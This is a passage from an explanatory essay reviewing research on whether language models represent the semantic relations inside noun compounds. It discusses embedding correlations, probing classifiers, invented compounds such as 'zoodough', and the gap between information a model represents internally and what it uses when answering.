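These correlations are small. Even 0.21 means that shared relations account for only about 4% of the variation in similarity, and picking the best of 12 to 28 layers inflates the figures slightly. But a model could represent the relation quite clearly and still get a low correlation, because the embedding of *gas lamp* also has to represent that lamps give light, that gas burns and that the phrase sounds old-fashioned, all of which affects its similarity to other compounds.

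The values at the modifier are more surprising. When a model has processed only "It is a gas", it is in the same state whether the next word is *lamp*, *car* or *hose*. The correlation must therefore come from comparisons between different modifiers. *Gas* is more like *battery* than like *cabin*, since gas and batteries supply energy and a cabin is a place. That similarity is a clue to which lamps share a relation, and a model guessing from one noun would use the same kind of clue.

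The correlations were higher when the models read the nouns together. The difference was significant at almost every layer of LLaMA and at some layers of the other models. This is good evidence against the idea that the models only add up guesses based on each noun alone. It's weaker evidence against the idea that they rely on memory, because *gas lamp* is an established compound. A model may recognize it if it appeared often in the training data, but only when the nouns are together. Kendrick and colleagues suggest repeating their second experiment with novel compounds, which would help show whether the models rely on memory.

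In that second experiment, they used Devereux and Costello's human ratings of 18 relations for each of 60 compounds. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the 18 numbers for a compound from the model's embedding. They left out two compounds, i and j, trained the probe on the other 58, and counted the test as a success if

dist(Ŷᵢ, Yᵢ) + dist(Ŷⱼ, Yⱼ) < dist(Ŷᵢ, Yⱼ) + dist(Ŷⱼ, Yᵢ)

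Here Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the human judgments, Ŷᵢ and Ŷⱼ are the predictions, and dist is the mean squared error. Each prediction has to fit the judgments for its own compound better than those for the other compound. Guessing would succeed half the time. They ran this test on all 1,770 possible pairs.

For GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, the probe did better when the model had processed the nouns together. This made little difference for Phi-1 and LLaMA, and Kendrick and colleagues infer that those two models had learned in training which relations go with which words. But LLaMA had shown one of the clearest benefits from processing the nouns together in the first experiment. The results are compatible if the probe, which learns from human judgments, can combine information about the separate nouns that the plain similarity measure misses.

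### Zoodough

Invented words seem to solve the problem of memory. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 of them by randomly joining parts of existing compounds, as in *zoodough*, and tried to predict their embeddings from those of their parts. With embeddings from the company Mistral, the sum of the two parts' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.862 to the word's actual embedding, compared with 0.854 for existing compounds, where 1 is a perfect match.

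So the embeddings of new compounds are as predictable as those of old ones, and Nagar and colleagues call them highly compositional. But this is a very weak kind of compositionality. A sum is the same in either order, so the method makes the same prediction for *zoodough* and *doughzoo*, and would do so for *dog house* and *house dog*. It therefore can't capture the difference between a house for a dog and a dog that lives in a house. A method with separate weights for the first and second parts did somewhat better, at 0.925, but that doesn't show that the embedding contains the relation either.

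Some studies measure something other than the relation between the nouns. *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (2025) tried to predict how far the meanings of 868 German compounds follow from their parts. The early layers were the most useful, whereas Kendrick and colleagues found the relation mainly in the middle and later layers. The German results were clearly worse than earlier ones for English.

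### Information that nobody uses

Even a perfect probe would show only that information about the relation is present. Tratz and Hovy's classifier could name the relation for 48% of compounds from the last letters of the nouns, so information about relations can be present without any understanding of them. The same may be true of an embedding. Representing gas and batteries as similar helps a model predict words, because similar words follow them. The relation may then be recoverable from the embedding even if the model doesn't use it to answer a question about what a gas lamp is.

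Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared models' internal representations with their answers in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. They tested three versions each of LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. One task used compounds that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "trenchcoat", which is a coat, and "turncoat", which is not. Scores ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models were not reliably better. For example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 67%, while the 13-billion version scored 46%. Inside the models, however, the difference between the two kinds of word was detectable throughout, at a level that changed little between versions.

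Another task tested whether adjectives carry over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on F1. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score if the two answers were equally common, so these models' answers probably did not depend on the adjective. Probes trained on the models' internal states still predicted the right answers better than chance.

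A mismatch of this kind may arise because the models represented the distinction without using it in their answers, or because the probes, which were trained on labeled examples, worked out the answers from more basic information about the words. Either way, the probe's success would be a poor guide to what the model can do. A model's wrong answer also doesn't prove that it lacked the information.

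To test whether a model uses what it represents, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes too. For the gas lamp group, they could isolate the part of the embedding that separates *gas lamp* and *battery lamp* from *cabin lamp*, then alter that part while the model explains *cabin lamp*. If the model began to describe a lamp powered by cabins, its answer would depend on the relation. If it only began to talk about gas, the change would have affected the noun and not the relation. Dhar and colleagues list such interventions as future work, and Kendrick and colleagues likewise note that their probes give no information about causes.
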